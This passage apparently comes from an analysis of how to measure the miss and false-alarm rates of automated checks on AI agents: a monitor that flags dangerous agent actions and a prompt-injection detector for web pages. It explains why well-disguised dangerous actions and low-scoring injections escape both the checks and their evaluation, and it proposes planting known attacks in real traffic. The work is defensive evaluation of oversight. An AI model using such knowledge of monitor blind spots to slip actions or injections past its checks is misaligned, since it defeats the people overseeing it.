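The same problem affects error rates from any deployed system. Anthropic collected its 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed couldn't enter the set, and these may also be the hardest for an automated check to catch. If so, the real miss rate is higher than 17%.

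The false-alarm rate has a smaller error in the other direction. Ordinary traffic may contain a few real attacks, and counting correctly blocked attacks as false alarms makes the rate look slightly too high. If the rate is 0.4% and one in 1,000 inputs is an attack, up to a quarter of the apparent false alarms could be correct blocks.

A company could estimate how much its system misses by reading a random sample of what the system allowed. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the system misses 17% of those, reviewers would read about 5,900 allowed actions for each miss they found. If 8 web pages per million contain an injection and the detector catches 65% of them, reviewers would read about 360,000 allowed pages per miss. They would also have to recognise an injection that the detector had missed. Sampling more heavily from texts that scored just below the cut-off would find misses faster,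 but it would not help find well-disguised injections with very low scores.

Planting known attacks in real traffic, much as Apollo did with recorded sessions, is more practical. It measures how often the detector misses the planted attacks when they are surrounded by text the system actually sees. The miss rate for real attacks could be higher or lower, depending on how closely they resemble the planted ones.
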